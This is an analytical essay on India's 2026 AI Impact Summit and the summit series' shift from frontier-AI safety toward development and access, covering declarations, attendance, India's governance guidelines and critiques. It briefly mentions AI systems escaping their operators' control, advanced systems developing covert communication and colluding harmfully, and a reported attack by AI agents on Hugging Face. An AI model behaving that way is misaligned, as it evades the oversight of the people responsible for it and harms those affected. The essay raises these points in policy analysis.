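# India's AI Impact Summit and the move of the global AI summits from safety to development

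## The AI summits before New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in a series of international meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with each other and with the companies that build it. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France the third in Paris in February 2025.

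The first summit dealt with the dangers of the most powerful AI systems, while the fourth, in New Delhi, dealt mainly with how countries that do not build such systems could get access to them and use them. India took this shift toward development furthest, but it was well under way at the Paris summit a year earlier.

### Bletchley Park, 2023

Britain focused its summit narrowly on frontier AI. The term means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer questions across many fields. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may be ordinary two years later. The governments at Bletchley also included systems built for a single kind of task if these could do as much harm as the leading general models.

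Britain convened the summit to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which the participants agreed on the first day, gives fuller reasons. The signatories reasoned that the risks of frontier models are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do. They also noted that the technology was changing fast, that investment in it was accelerating, and that many of the risks cross borders, so governments need to handle them together.

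The declaration discusses severe harm in the fourth of its ten paragraphs, after three on the benefits of AI and everyday problems such as bias and privacy. The governments distinguished deliberate misuse of a model from unintended loss of control, where a system does not act as people meant it to. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which frontier systems might amplify. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from these models' most significant capabilities.

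In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and to develop their own risk-based policies, which could differ according to national law. They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains an early, weak frontier-risk commitment, which is a promise by a government or company to assess, limit or disclose severe dangers from frontier AI. The governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", but they set no limit on any model and no date for any safety measure.

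The breadth of support for the Bletchley Declaration was more striking than its content. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity and close the "development gap", which was a minor part of the declaration but part of what India would later make central.

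The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a smaller meeting of leaders and AI companies on the second day, about how states and developers should work together to test models. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States took part, as did the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. India, China and all African and Latin American governments were absent. Some of these countries had helped describe the dangers of AI, but at this stage they were not involved in measuring them.

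One result of the Bletchley summit was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. Britain announced an institute that ministers described to Parliament as the world's first. By January 2025, nine countries and the European Union's AI Office had formed a network of such bodies. Kenya was the only African member, and India did not belong.

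Ministers also told Parliament about a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. It was meant to give governments a common account of what frontier models could do and what risks they posed. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out shortly before the Paris summit.

The third result was that the summit became a series. Alice Chambers reported in the trade press at the time that South Korea would co-host a virtual summit within six months and France would hold the next in-person meeting.

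The Seoul summit still focused on frontier AI but gave more attention to the technology's opportunities. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety pledges there and promised that at the Paris summit they would present their plans for managing severe risks.

### Paris, 2025

France renamed the AI Safety Summit, which Britain had hosted at Bletchley, the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired it with President Emmanuel Macron. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares attendance at the two meetings. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people representing 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The themes also widened to include investment, culture and creativity, the environmental impact of AI, and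 access for poorer countries. France also announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments for its own AI sector.

*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes a working group that met for seven months before the Paris summit, starting in 2024. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired it together. Its members came from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Its topics included safety frameworks, ethics guidelines, technical standards and public policy in general. India therefore helped widen the agenda before it had a summit of its own.

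The wider agenda had support in the Global South, the political grouping of developing countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. These countries had few frontier AI companies and a strong interest in who would get to use what others built. The UN Secretary-General warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots", in which most developing nations are "left out in the cold". In Paris, Modi asked for collective efforts on governance and standards that would "address risks and build trust". He treated risk as something for governments to manage together and did not single out frontier AI.

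The Paris summit produced a short Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its signatories called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*), so safety had become one of seven desirable qualities. According to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they organised their actions under science, solutions and policy standards. The concrete steps were a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, further work on AI's environmental impact, and a network of observatories to study its effect on jobs. The statement had no counterpart to the Bletchley passage on catastrophic harm. CSIS judged that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is a little too strong, since the statement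 still called for AI to be "safe".

Discussion of frontier risk went on in the side events, where Bengio presented his findings. There were around 100 of these events over about ten days. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign.

About 60 countries and regional bodies did sign, including China. The United States and Britain did not.

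Washington gave no formal reason, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted. CSIS relayed reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best evidence of the administration's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day, available in full in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that an earlier conference had been named for safety, but that he was there that morning to talk about "AI opportunity".

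At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance argued that strict rules would stifle the AI industry just as it was taking off and would fall hardest on small firms. He cited Europe's data protection law, saying some companies had found it easier to block European users than to bear the cost of complying. He also said the loudest calls for rules often came from companies that already dominated the market, so governments should ask whether a given safety rule protected the public or those companies. In his view, the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

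Vance's point about incumbents is serious, and people who have no sympathy for the rest of the speech can accept it. But it concerns who gains from a rule and does not settle whether the danger behind the rule is real. Vance did not discuss biological misuse or loss of control, the risks that the United States had recognised at Bletchley fifteen months earlier under President Biden. He was concerned instead that hostile governments would steal American AI and use it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He ended by saying that his position did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", a qualification that most quotations leave out.

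R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting precautionary, European-style regulation and credited him with resetting the international debate. That overstates his influence on the summit series, because the French and Indian chairs had been working on a broader agenda since the previous year.

Britain's reasons for refusing to sign are less clear. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, repeated that explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross identified a sentence in the statement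 that Britain could not accept. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, said he found it difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

Others suspected that Britain wanted to please Washington, which Downing Street denied. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, welcomed the decision partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Britain's stated objection, however, was that the text was too weak on security, which is close to the opposite of Vance's complaint. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

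### How the series works

Both refusals were possible and carried few consequences because summit declarations are voluntary. A government that endorses one publicly supports the text but takes on no legal duty. Declarations do not need parliamentary ratification, and courts cannot apply them. States lose no rights by declining to sign, and those that sign but do nothing face embarrassment at most. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) described the international efforts so far as limited, non-binding and based on principles, and called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream".

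*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo written before the Paris summit by a group that included Bengio and Google DeepMind staff, argued that the lack of a formal framework had helped at the start because governments joined readily when joining bound them to little. It also argued that regular meetings kept governments and companies under pressure to have something to show, and that the involvement of heads of state encouraged companies to give safety a higher priority. These are the judgements of people close to the process, several of whom had an interest in its continuing. The pressure they describe also depends on each new host asking about the last summit's promises. CSIS found that many companies had drawn up the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but that none presented one in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

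The summit series has no charter, membership or permanent secretariat. Hosts volunteer one at a time, with no agreed procedure for choosing them. The host names the summit, picks its themes, decides whom to invite and appoints the people who run the preparatory groups.

Diplomats and experts usually work on a summit declaration for weeks and leave only a few disputed passages, in square brackets, for the leaders to settle, according to the news magazine Worldcrunch's coverage of Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is dated 7 February, three days before the Paris summit opened, and a cover note describes it as the text "to be adopted" there. Governments other than the host can bargain over the wording or refuse to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, but they have much less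 say over what the document is about.

Velasco and colleagues warned that a host that sets the agenda with little input from others may get decisive results but look only after its own national interests. They also noted that later hosts might have less expertise in the safety of advanced AI than the first hosts had. They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. The first, for the leading AI countries, would always deal with advanced AI, and a committee of its members would set the agenda. The second would include more countries, and the host could choose which public benefits of AI to cover.

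The plan would have kept frontier risk on the agenda whichever country hosted, but it would have made the summits somewhat less legitimate. The memo's list of possible members for the first track had 16 names, including India, China and the United Arab Emirates but no African or Latin American country. Most of the Global South would have joined only the discussion of opportunities, while a smaller group dealt with dangers that could affect everyone. The memo supported addressing the Global South's concerns at the summits and acknowledged that any narrow membership could look exclusive.

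They also conceded that a summit on safety alone might seem preoccupied with the negative side of AI. *The AI Summit Series*, by GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, weighed the same trade-off after three summits. It found that the wider scope had allowed more rounded conversations, but had also led to overlap with other forums and little continuity between meetings.

Governments did not adopt the two-track plan. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler et al., July 2026) found that the series still ran on informal structures and host-driven agendas. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits and relying instead on United Nations processes and other existing bodies. But the French presidency had already announced at the close of the Paris summit that India would host the next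 one. India took over a series that had no standing obligation to discuss frontier AI.

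## India's case for putting development first

Indian ministers had argued for a development agenda for more than two years before the New Delhi summit. They believed that most countries' main problem with AI was having too little of it. They made this case in speeches, ministerial declarations and India's policy paper on governing AI at home.

### The argument

Modi summarized India's case in his opening address in Paris in February 2025. According to the text on his official website, PMIndia, he accepted that governments must manage risks but said that governance also meant ensuring access for everyone, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money were scarcest. S. Krishnan, the most senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, similarly complained that a few global players held the computing power, data and models. He was writing in the foreword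 to the national policy paper, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025).

AI adoption grew almost twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South, according to Microsoft research cited by Simanjuntak (2026) of the Asia Society Policy Institute. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) estimate that India generates nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of its data centre capacity.

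Language data is also scarce, though less obviously. Charukeshi Bhatt, one of the Carnegie India essayists, explains that a model trained mainly on a few languages may answer fluently in another while relying on reasoning carried over from the languages it was mainly trained on. A user with no other source of advice cannot tell. This matters most for questions about local law or farming, where the right answer depends on the place. Bhatt also cites research in Africa, where native speakers found digitised versions of their languages alien because developers had drawn them largely from government documents and legislation. She concludes that broader language data makes models more effective as well as fairer, so developers have their own reasons to pay for it.

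India's main moral argument is that exclusion is itself a harm. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, Modi said that new technology should not become another cause of the gap between North and South, according to PMIndia. A few weeks later he wrote on LinkedIn that he did not want the countries of the Global South to be the last to benefit from AI, as Business Standard's *With AI, India looks to take giant leap to empower citizens* (2023) reported. The Indian policy paper promises better diagnosis in rural clinics, teaching in local languages and help for farmers facing a changing climate. On this view, anyone who wants to slow AI down for safety's sake has to count the harm to people who would have gained from these things.

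How much they would have gained depends on whether the applications work at scale. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, who support the Indian agenda, write in the same Carnegie India collection that many promising projects are stuck in "pilot purgatory", where a trial succeeds but nobody extends it.

India's advocates also object to the cost of complying with rules. The committee that drafted the Guidelines advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals, licences and similar requirements unless necessary, and warned against burdensome regulation while the industry was young. As in other industries, a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over its sales, while a new one cannot.

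That is a reasonable argument about domestic regulation, which was the committee's subject, but a weaker one against rules on frontier risk. A rule covering only the most capable models would first affect a handful of companies, nearly all of them foreign, while most Indian firms build applications on other people's models. As latecomers, Indian firms would still lose out if governments set the limit low enough to cover smaller models, or if foreign developers responded by raising prices or withholding their models.

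### From the G20 to the Guidelines

India's development agenda predates the AI summits, although the first summit, at Bletchley, gave India a position to argue against. India held the 2023 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, whose leaders met in New Delhi that September, two months before Bletchley. In their declaration, the leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to AI that would maximise its benefits and take account of its risks. They also promised to share those benefits fairly and to keep discussing international governance. Safety was one of about a dozen concerns they listed.

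In December 2023 India hosted a meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a body of 29 members that brings governments together with outside experts. In his speech there, Modi focused more on what AI systems can do than he did in later speeches. According to PMIndia, he asked for a global framework for the ethical use of AI and suggested an audit that would grade AI tools red, yellow or green by their capabilities. The proposal was only a sketch, but it resembled the model testing that governments had discussed at Bletchley a month earlier.

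The ministers at that meeting combined the two concerns. Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reports that they unanimously committed to a global framework for safe and trusted AI that would benefit all countries, including the Global South. Lokmat Times reported that they also backed projects to give researchers fair access to computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds.

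India then served as GPAI's lead chair for 2024, and a declaration adopted in New Delhi that year merged GPAI's work with that of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. In Belgrade that December, GPAI ministers said the merger brought OECD members and GPAI countries together "on equal footing" (GPAI, 2024). This was a gain for India, which belonged to GPAI but not to the OECD. The merger did not by itself admit the many developing countries that belonged to neither.

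By the Paris summit, Modi's emphasis had moved. He still wanted common standards and still named cybersecurity, disinformation and deepfakes as problems. On the fear that machines might surpass human intelligence, he said that only humans held the key to humanity's future. This makes people responsible but leaves open how they would keep control of such machines. In his closing remarks, also on PMIndia, he offered to host the next summit.

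The clearest account of Indian policy is the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the technology ministry published on 5 November 2025. After an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 submissions, the ministry appointed a new committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, to revise it. The committee included Abhishek Singh, the official who had co-chaired the governance working group for the Paris summit, so he helped shape India's position both at home and abroad.

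The committee adopted seven principles, which it called sutras and adapted from a report for India's central bank. The one that attracted most attention, "Innovation over Restraint", is milder than its title. It puts responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint when all else is equal. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now, because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights, information technology and crime already covered many of the harms. It wanted regulators in each sector to govern how AI is used, not the underlying technology. Companies would begin with voluntary measures, some of which might later become compulsory.

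Krishnan told the press that the government had deliberately chosen not to introduce prescriptive regulation at this stage, according to *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners. The government repeated the message in an explainer on 15 February 2026, the day before the summit opened. In it, the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2026), linked choosing innovation over restraint to competitiveness and to India's goal of becoming a developed country by 2047.

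### What India stood to gain

India had its own interests in this agenda, including investment, and its officials were fairly open about them. Before the summit, Amazon and Microsoft had together promised more than $50 billion in new investment, and Simanjuntak expected Modi to use the event to present India as a leading growth market. Singh and colleagues put the AI investment announced around the summit at more than $200 billion. Most of that came from Indian companies. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Enterprises pledged $100 billion by 2035. These pledges cover many years, and much can change before the money is spent.

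The government also wanted to help domestic firms. The drafting committee's terms of reference included the global competitiveness of Indian companies. By August 2025 the government was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, at subsidised rates. It had also chosen four start-ups to build Indian foundation models, large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and was covering up to a quarter of their computing costs. It gave 40 percent of that support as grants and took equity in return for the rest.

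India's remaining interest was its standing as a voice for developing countries, a role for which it had rivals. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, noted in January 2026 that Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates were also competing for AI investment. It added that India sells software platforms and services to other countries in the Global South, so it is a supplier to some of the countries it speaks for. A government with no AI industry may want cheap, reliable access to AI and care little whether Indian firms become competitive.

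Profiting from the solution to a general problem doesn't make India wrong about the problem, but it helps explain why Indian policy was most developed in areas that combined access, investment and domestic industry.

### Harm to countries without frontier AI

People who worry about severe risks draw a different conclusion from the same inequality. If a few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, everyone else is exposed to failures they did not cause. The governments at Bletchley had already said that many of the risks cross borders. A disease engineered with a model's help would also reach countries that could not afford the model, as would a cyberattack by a system that had escaped its operators' control. Poorer countries might also suffer more. Mittal and Singh list overstretched public health systems among the problems that make AI useful in the Global South, and those systems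 would have to cope with an epidemic.

In a Carnegie India essay, Konark Bhandari, an analyst close to Indian policy, relays a warning from other Carnegie scholars that countries such as India could suffer AI's harms while gaining few of its benefits, and could face adversaries armed with frontier AI. In response, he wants India to win a place in the AI hardware supply chain, for example in packaging and testing chips, to give it bargaining power with the countries that control the technology. That might improve India's access to frontier models, but it would do little to make them safer unless India used its bargaining power for that purpose.

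Part of India's answer on severe risk is in the Guidelines, which treat the subject more seriously than the slogan about restraint suggests. They list loss of control as one of six categories of risk and consider that advanced systems might develop covert ways of communicating and work together in harmful ways. The drafting committee recommended human checks at critical decisions, and automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for people, as in some financial trading. It also wanted India's new AI Safety Institute to test systems and take part in the international network of such institutes.

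These measures mostly concern the use of AI inside India. A financial regulator can require a circuit breaker in a trading system, but it has little influence over how a company in California trains a model. By choosing to govern uses of AI rather than the technology itself, the committee left the dangers that arise in development to foreign governments, AI companies or international agreement. It did want India to take part in that diplomacy, and it named the coming summit as a place to produce results.

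Another difficulty is that the committee wanted India's risk framework to rest on empirical evidence of harm and told regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". This works well for deepfakes or fraud, where regulators can learn from accumulating cases, but badly for a disaster that has not happened yet and would be too harmful to allow even once. The committee partly allowed for this by recommending foresight research and simulation exercises, and its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks and capabilities.

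India's best reply is that many countries lack the means to check AI for danger. The committee pointed out that developers need computing power and representative data to run safety evaluations. Governments need them too, and a government without computers or trained testers has to take the word of foreign laboratories or the safety institutes of richer states. Most developing countries had no part in the testing talks at Bletchley or in the network of institutes that followed. On this argument, wider access is part of what safety requires. That is a good reason to add access to a safety agenda, but it is not a reason to take frontier risk off the agenda, because a government with new testing equipment would still need something to test for and someone to report the results to.

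### The AI Now Institute's critique

The AI Now Institute criticised the Indian agenda on different grounds in an essay published about a month before the summit. It argued that the series had moved further from holding companies to account with each change of name, from safety to action to impact, and that voluntary pledges create an "illusion of progress" while the companies carry on as before. It did not want to return to the Bletchley approach either, because it thought the earlier summits had concentrated on a narrow set of future dangers and neglected harms already under way, such as those to workers, competition and children online.

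The essay mainly criticises the idea of access. India planned to discuss "democratising" AI resources. AI Now argued that governments could read this as a challenge to the few companies that own most of the computing power and the leading models, or as a plan to give everyone a chatbot, and it expected the second reading. OpenAI was offering tools to Indian teachers, Anthropic was promoting uses in farming and education, and Google was working on healthcare and using India to test and improve its models. These efforts give Indians more AI and give the companies users and data, but the companies keep control of the models.

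AI Now's best evidence comes from India's own record with digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems for identity, payments and data exchange that India presents as a model for AI. India's payments protocol is open, yet Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate the market. Automated systems that decide who receives welfare have wrongly cut people off, with little redress. The essay gives no figure for how many people this affected and does not weigh them against those the systems served, so it supports a warning about design more than a judgment of the whole programme. But the payments example is hard for India to dismiss, because it shows that a few large firms can dominate an open system.

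A few weeks earlier, in December 2025, India's government had answered the charge of weak accountability in general terms. The Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the Guidelines did not permit unrestricted use of high-risk AI and that sector regulators remained responsible for enforcement. The committee gave this some substance in the Guidelines by proposing compulsory complaint channels and liability in proportion to a firm's role, the level of risk and the care it had taken. AI Now's claim that governance had stopped being the government's problem is too strong, since Indian regulators keep their legal powers and can apply existing law to AI.

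The answer is less convincing on two points. The committee relied heavily on measures that nobody can enforce, such as self-certification, reputation and peer pressure. It also relied on confidential reports of AI incidents, which may well bring more problems to light but carry no penalties for the companies that file them. The committee named market concentration as a risk to the AI supply chain, but its main response was cheaper computing and better data for Indian developers, which lowers the cost of entering the market without changing who owns the leading models.

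AI Now also complained that it was unclear who would bear the burdens of development projects. Data centres are one example. Adarsh Ranjan, in the Carnegie India collection, found that India had no national policy on building and running them, and that developers could build one without a full environmental impact assessment. Many existing centres are in cities already short of water.

### Access to AI, or a say in how it is governed

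In this debate, "inclusion" covers two demands. A country may want access to AI, so that its people and firms can use the technology and build on it. It may also want a say in decisions about AI, such as which risks governments address and what they require of developers. A country could have either without the other. All its clinics might have a good model in the local language while its government had no influence on how the developer tested that model, or its government might sit on every international committee while the country had very few computers.

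At the 2023 meeting of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), India's junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the Global South had to be included as the world shaped the future of AI, as Lokmat Times' *India for inclusion of Global South as world shapes future of AI* (2023) reported. A Research Data Alliance forum notice, *Building upon the Global Partnership on AI Ministerial Declaration New Delhi 2023*, said that India as chair aimed to bring more developing countries into the conversation, pool resources and spread the use of AI. In Paris, Modi asked for GPAI to become "truly global" and to take more account of the Global South's priorities, concerns and needs.

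The demands for access were much more specific than the demands for a say. They covered computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds, and India could point to a domestic programme as an example. In his two Paris speeches, Modi proposed no seats, votes or powers for the countries he wanted to include, and no means for them to influence the developers of frontier AI.

These demands were also made on behalf of governments, whereas civil society groups wanted a say for the people AI systems affect. AI Now pointed out that the second day of each summit was spent in closed meetings between governments and companies, with very few civil society representatives present. Bhatt argues that earlier summits treated inclusion largely as a matter of how many parties took part. She wants farmers, teachers and health workers to help create language data, as paid and skilled work.

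India's case comes closest to the safety argument on the question of who has a say in governance. Countries that would suffer if a frontier model failed, but have no control over it, have a strong claim to help decide how its developer tests it. India was well placed to make that claim, as a large country outside the small group of frontier developers and as host of the next summit. Modi could have made it by returning to his 2023 idea of grading AI tools by their capabilities, but he did not raise the idea again in Paris.

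## How the agenda was rebuilt and what room safety kept

India changed the summit's name, themes, working groups and attendees. Most of these changes favoured the use of AI over the study of its dangers. One of the seven working groups still dealt with safety, as did a scientific report that India had not commissioned and a good deal of discussion at side events.

### The name and the consultation

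France had called its meeting the AI Action Summit, but India chose the name AI Impact Summit. India's technology ministry explained the change in June 2025, when it asked for ideas on MyGov, the government's website for citizens' comments. In its notice, *Public Consultation* (2025), the ministry announced a "strategic shift, from action to measurable impact".

The word "impact" suits things an organiser can count, such as users, projects and money invested, better than it suits disaster prevention, where success means that nothing happens. A host could still measure safety work, for example by counting the models that outside testers examined before release, but India did not define impact that way.

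The consultation ran from 6 to 30 June. The ministry invited suggestions on themes, priorities and outcomes, and MyGov showed 530 submissions about a week before the consultation closed. Anyone with an internet connection could take part, unlike in the preparations for Bletchley. But the ministry had announced the new direction in the consultation notice, so the government had chosen the summit's purpose before the public could comment.

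### Three sutras and seven chakras

The organisers built the summit around three principles, which they called sutras: People, Planet and Progress. These are separate from the seven sutras in India's domestic guidelines. Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government background paper, defines "People" as covering rights, access to services, trust and a fair share of the benefits, "Planet" as energy efficiency and climate, and "Progress" as growth, skills and productivity. None of the three was written with severe risk in mind, though a government worried about it could have raised it under "People".

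The work itself went on in seven groups, each with its own theme. India called them chakras, from the Sanskrit word for wheel.

| Chakra | What the Indian government wanted from it |
|---|---|
| Human Capital | Fair access to training, and help for workers whose jobs change |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI designed from the start for diverse communities |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards |
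| Science | Wider international cooperation in research that uses AI |
| Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency | AI that uses less energy and fewer resources |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fairer access to the basic resources for building AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Productivity and development through wider use |

Foreign governments helped chair the groups that prepared the summit. Brazil and Japan led Safe and Trusted AI, and the Netherlands and Indonesia led the group on economic growth, according to the OECD's *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory's activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Each pair combined a rich country with a developing one. The Press Information Bureau counted more than 100 countries across the seven groups, far more than took part in the talks on testing at Bletchley. Chairing gave Brazil and Indonesia something closer to a say in governance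 than anything Modi had proposed in Paris.

Giving the seven themes equal rank also meant that none had priority for ministers' time. Abhishek Singh now headed the government's IndiaAI Mission and was a lead organiser of the summit. In an interview for *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* (2026), published in Transformer, an online publication about AI, he gave three goals, none of which was safety. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as a provider of AI services to the world, and governments would work on wider access to computing, data and algorithms.

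Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the advocacy group AI Safety Connect, told Transformer that such a broad agenda risked diluting the work begun at Bletchley. Singh disagreed and called the agenda "quite wide and comprehensive". Lucia Velasco, lead author of the two-track proposal, questioned whether a meeting that included everyone could handle the hardest subjects. She thought it would make no sense to discuss signs of rogue behaviour in the newest model with every country, and that an AI superpower had little incentive to talk about national security with states that build no such systems.

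The looser structure had an advantage. *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research (CPPR) in Kochi, points out that countries could join the areas that suited their capacities without agreeing on a single binding text. That probably explains some of the high participation. The structure also let a government join the groups on skills or farming and leave safety to others.

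### From 100 guests to hundreds of thousands

Britain had limited its summit to 100 attendees. India held a public exhibition alongside the diplomatic meetings, with more than 300 exhibitors in ten themed pavilions, and extended the event by a day, to 21 February, because so many people came.

Estimates of attendance at the India summit vary widely. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, NBC News, 2026) gives more than 250,000 registered attendees. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by Brookings researchers who took part, puts the number at 300,000. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India report approximately 600,000 in-person attendees. Part of the gap may come from what was counted, since registrations can include people who stayed at home and a count of entries over six days can include the same person several times. Even the lowest figure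 is 2,500 times the attendance at Bletchley.

S. Krishnan of the technology ministry said the crowds were part of a deliberate effort to democratise the summit and give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. Brookings, which reported his explanation, also noted the excitement among thousands of young engineers. The exhibition gave Indian firms a showcase and foreign companies a market, and Brookings concluded that the event was more of a trade show than a policy conference. That week, OpenAI announced a partnership with the Tata Group, and Anthropic announced one with Infosys.

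The summit's openness had drawbacks. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, described queues so long that some delegates missed the panels they were due to speak on. Attendees told Jett and Perlo that the summit was open to far more people than earlier ones but drew fewer of the senior officials and executives who make policy. More than 20 heads of state and government attended, but neither the United States nor China sent its leader. The summit also clashed with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

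### Who had a platform

The most prominent sessions took place on 19 February. At the leaders' plenary, heads of state, ministers and international organisations set out their priorities. That evening, at the CEO roundtable, company executives met government leaders to discuss investment, research and the use of AI. For security reasons, the public could not attend that day.

Contributors to the online magazine Tech Policy Press, cited by CPPR, objected that company heads sat with heads of government while labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no comparable place. CPPR also reports Amnesty International's objection that the summits produced non-binding instruments and a belief that technology would solve the problem. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran one of the few panels on competition, although the power of a few large firms affects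 most of what India wanted to discuss.

Krishnan's claim and this complaint are about different things. The summit was much easier to enter than Bletchley, and civil society organisations held many of the side events, but attending did not give them influence over the agenda or the final texts. *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, warns that without deeper engagement the summits could reproduce the power imbalances they are meant to correct. Bletchley had not given civil society an equal platform either, but its hosts had not presented the event as democratic.

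Perrigo described some of the same division outside the hall, where motorcades closed roads and the authorities had reportedly evicted homeless people from the road to the venue. Even people who work on AI's harms disagreed about the inclusive message. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, told him she liked that the summit took happiness and welfare seriously, and said no credible Western summit would have used the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, was still waiting to hear about lost jobs, power supply and the effect on artists.

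### The Safe and Trusted AI group

Singh told Transformer that the safety and security of frontier models "remain on the table". He also said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that over the previous two years "the worst has not come true". He still cited Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence of the risks.

The second of those remarks is a weak reason for giving severe risk less attention. Two years without a catastrophe is little evidence about models that did not exist during those years, and Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only the week before that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest ones. By October 2026, however, Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of Singh's own organisation, the IndiaAI Mission, spoke of a dire need for regulation and guardrails (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of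 AI safety regulation talks*). He cited Mythos, a highly restricted Anthropic model, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The group that Brazil and Japan chaired had a broad task, which the Press Information Bureau described as strengthening governments' capacity and helping countries learn from each other. The bureau's list of India's contributions included 13 projects on matters such as bias, transparency and accountability, and a scheme to bring affordable AI to informal workers. The scheme would be hard to recognise as safety work in the sense used at the Bletchley summit.

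Amlan Mohanty, a fellow at Carnegie India who advises the government, defended this breadth. He told Jett and Perlo that the summit took "a very expansive view of what safety means", one that went beyond malicious use, cybersecurity and national security. He added that governments needed data on jobs and economic change to make good policy. That is a fair argument for adding subjects, but it would be more persuasive if the summit had kept the old ones in its main texts and dealt thoroughly with the new ones. The version of the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs has a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", which drops the word "safe" from the group's name. On jobs, Perrigo heard little about the danger that AI coding tools pose to India's technology workers.

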